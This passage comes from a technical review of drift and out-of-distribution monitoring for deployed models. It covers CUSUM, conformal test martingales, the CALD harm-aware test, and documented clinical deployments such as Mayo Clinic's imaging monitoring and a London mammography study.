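Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. For a stream that switches entirely to the low-contrast source, $k = 0.775$. By a standard approximation, $h = 8.3$ then gives one false alarm per million inputs and an average delay of about 11 inputs. For the 2% trickle, $k = 0.0155$, and the average delay at the same false-alarm rate is about 12,000 inputs.

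Because $k$ is so small, the held-out mean must be very accurate. A mean estimated from 5,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.014 standard deviations, almost as large as $k$. An error of that size in the wrong direction would cut the average interval between false alarms from a million inputs to about 60,000.

### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, so it is certain to raise one eventually. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

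The method turns each surprisal into a conformal p-value and bets against the p-values being uniform. The bettor starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$. Before each input arrives, the bettor chooses $\epsilon_t$ to be −1, 0 or 1, and the wealth then changes by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(1 + \epsilon_t(p_t - \tfrac12)\big).$$

If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform. The average multiplier is then 1, so no strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality says that

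$$\Pr\big(\text{there is some } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. If that happened with a probability above $\alpha$, the expected wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that applies this rule to anomaly p-values, with $\alpha = 0.001$.

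If OOD inputs have p-values near zero, each correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so twelve raise it above 100. Bets in the other direction detect inputs that are too likely. But a bettor who bets on every input loses about 0.045 nats of log-wealth per in-distribution input. After 1,000 of these, it takes about 111 extra OOD inputs to recover the losses.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) address this problem in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by dividing the starting wealth among many bettors. Each bettor waits until its own start time, so one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. They tested the method on photographs by monitoring the entropy of a classifier's predicted class probabilities. After 8,000 clean images, the stream switched entirely to corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier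 martingale that also used a fixed reference set.

The delay still grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with an all-time limit on false alarms can avoid this, even if it knows both distributions.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use martingales to monitor a model's errors, which requires labels. When they changed the relation between inputs and labels in three tabular datasets, the martingales raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier sequential test with the same 1% false-alarm limit. Ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast as the new weighted version.

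The weighted version is useful because it can ignore harmless changes. When a second martingale, computed only from the inputs, detects a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It then uses the classifier to reweight the reference data to resemble the new inputs, and raises the main alarm only if the errors still look unusual. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, but Prinster and colleagues have since added it.

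### Correlated inputs

Successive video frames are correlated, as patches from one image are, but the correlation fades as the frames get further apart. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the surprisals of frames $j$ apart, the effective sample size is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}(1 - j/M)\,\rho_j}.$$

When the correlation at lag $j$ decays as $\rho^j$, the effective sample size of a long window of $M$ frames is approximately $M(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, 190 frames are equivalent to about ten independent images. With $\rho = 0.99$, a minute of video at 30 frames per second is equivalent to about nine.

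The bootstrap threshold comes from batches of independently drawn held-out inputs, so it is far too tight for video. At $\rho = 0.9$, the true standard deviation of the window average is about 4.4 times the bootstrap estimate, and a test designed for a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 55% of in-distribution windows. For a test centred on the held-out mean, the operator can multiply the threshold by $\sqrt{M/M_{\text{eff}}}$, which is 4.4 here. The operator can also cut held-out recordings into unbroken blocks of $M$ frames and set the threshold from the block averages, which avoids estimating the correlations.

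Correlation has one advantage: OOD frames also tend to arrive in runs, so a window may be close to a pure batch.

Correlated frames also invalidate the conformal guarantee, because they are not exchangeable. After one unusual frame, the next is probably unusual too, so a betting test can accumulate evidence of a change from the streak even if nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) presents a betting test that does not assume exchangeability. The test checks a model's predictions of each step given the steps before it, so applying it to video would require a model that predicts each frame from earlier ones.

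### Recalibrating on the stream

Ordinary changes in the stream eventually make old reference data out of date. But if an operator replaces that data with recent unlabelled inputs, any OOD inputs among them become part of the new reference data.

Suppose the OOD share rises by one percentage point a week and reaches 10% after ten weeks. By the earlier figures for the low-contrast source, a monitor that keeps its original reference then needs about 490 inputs to detect the 10% share. A monitor that recentres on the previous week's average has a change of only one point to detect, which takes about 49,000 inputs. If the share then stays at 10%, the recentred monitor has no change to detect.

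Standard conformal martingales have the same weakness, because they add each new input to the pool used to rank later ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes how this makes later OOD inputs look less unusual. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that after $T$ familiar inputs and $\ell$ new ones, this contamination can move a p-value by at most $\ell/(T+\ell)$. If $T$ is 1,000 and every OOD input is more surprising than every familiar one, the average p-value of a new OOD input is about 0.045 after 100 OOD inputs and 0.25 after 1,000.

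A fixed reference set prevents this, but its sampling error then affects every p-value. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a correction from each bet's payoff, based on a confidence band around the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference inputs, a 95% band of constant width extends 0.043 in each direction, so the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than that before the wealth tends to grow. OOD inputs must then make up more than 8.6% of the stream, even if they all have p-values of zero. Detecting a 1% share would take at least 74,000 reference inputs.

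WATCH's reweighting can also prevent an alarm when OOD inputs arrive. In one test on CIFAR-10, just under half of the incoming images had slightly altered brightness. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. That is the right result for someone who cares only about prediction errors, but not for someone who wants to find the altered images.

Using a separate reference for each data source can reduce the need to recalibrate. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated monitoring at several hospitals and found that checking each site separately improved the F1 score (a combined measure of missed shifts and false alarms) by 1.4% to 10.3% over checking the pooled predictions.

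### Harmful and harmless shifts

A detectable shift doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) includes a shift in census data that raised a classifier's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. Twelve of the 15 existing detectors tested flagged practically every shifted batch.

They propose a test called CALD for tabular foundation models, which train on millions of synthetic tables and then classify the rows of a new table in a single pass, using labelled rows as examples. For each unlabelled batch, CALD does the following:

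1. Set aside a small "anchor" set of labelled in-distribution rows.
2. Briefly retrain the model's final layers to classify the anchors correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch.
3. Record the loss on the anchors.
4. Flag the batch if this loss is below the 5th percentile of the losses from in-distribution batches that went through the same steps.

If the batch resembles the anchors, the two aims in step 2 conflict, which keeps the anchor loss high. If it doesn't, the model can change its predictions on the batch without doing worse on the anchors, so the anchor loss falls. With 50 calibration batches, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%.

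Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets with batches of 128. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method flagged on seven of the datasets, with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for comparison.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MMD |
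|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 46% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 100% |

CALD distinguishes harm from novelty better than MMD does, but not reliably. On Credit Default, CelebA and Camelyon17, the result depends heavily on the model. Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose a learning rate for each case, so the false-alarm bound doesn't cover these results. They report similar average performance with a fixed rate. Their proof that the anchor loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met its condition.

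They also show that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly, because accuracy depends on how many inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, while the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes an earlier monitor for neural networks that is also designed not to raise an alarm when a shift doesn't hurt accuracy.

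A shift can also be harmful but hard to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier's uncertainty reflects only doubt about which familiar label to assign, and that distance in its feature space shows only whether the features are unusual. Neither establishes whether an input comes from another distribution. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and a standard feature-distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

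Under normal approximations, a batch test with a 1% false alarm rate would need a batch of about 700 images to detect this difference 80% of the time if every image showed a dog, or about 70,000 images if dogs made up 10% of the stream.

### Documented deployments

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* says that monitoring of radiology AI is often manual and reactive. The Mayo Clinic has a more systematic approach, which Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI*. Its 17 imaging algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, and the team checks weekly for drift using control charts and tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The team bases its limits for scanner settings and patient demographics on the development data. It may update them after reports of adequate performance under new conditions, which helps it avoid accepting harmful changes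 as normal.

Two of the faults the team caught were much simpler than a shift in the images. The weekly run counts of two algorithms fell to zero, one because someone had renamed a type of scan and the other because of changes to the technical systems. No batch test on the images could have found these faults, because no images were reaching the algorithms.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. On the new scans, from 2023, it recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

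Yet the system separated cancers from normal scans equally well on old and new data, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both. The shift was harmful only because the threshold had stayed the same. Tracking accuracy would have revealed the problem slowly, because only 73 of the 9,266 cases were cancers. Kelly and colleagues also found large differences from week to week, which make drift hard to see.

Whether a shift is harmful can also depend on the model. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that, after an ultrasound software update, some models showed great potential to handle the new images, while others generalized poorly.

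In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window of scores from four classifiers that look for harmful prompts to language models. On constructed streams, the test detected 86.8% of shifts overall, with an average delay of about 40 prompts for a window of 100. However, these shifts were unusually large because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. On more varied production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated on representative traffic, which could itself contain OOD prompts.

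*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a real shift that entered a stream gradually. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admissions. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for a blood test. The model uses each patient's latest result, so its inputs mixed values from the old and new kits while patients were retested. The monitor flagged the change in mid-2023. The blood test had little effect on the model's predictions, but a similar change in a more important input could have affected patients' risk scores before anyone noticed.
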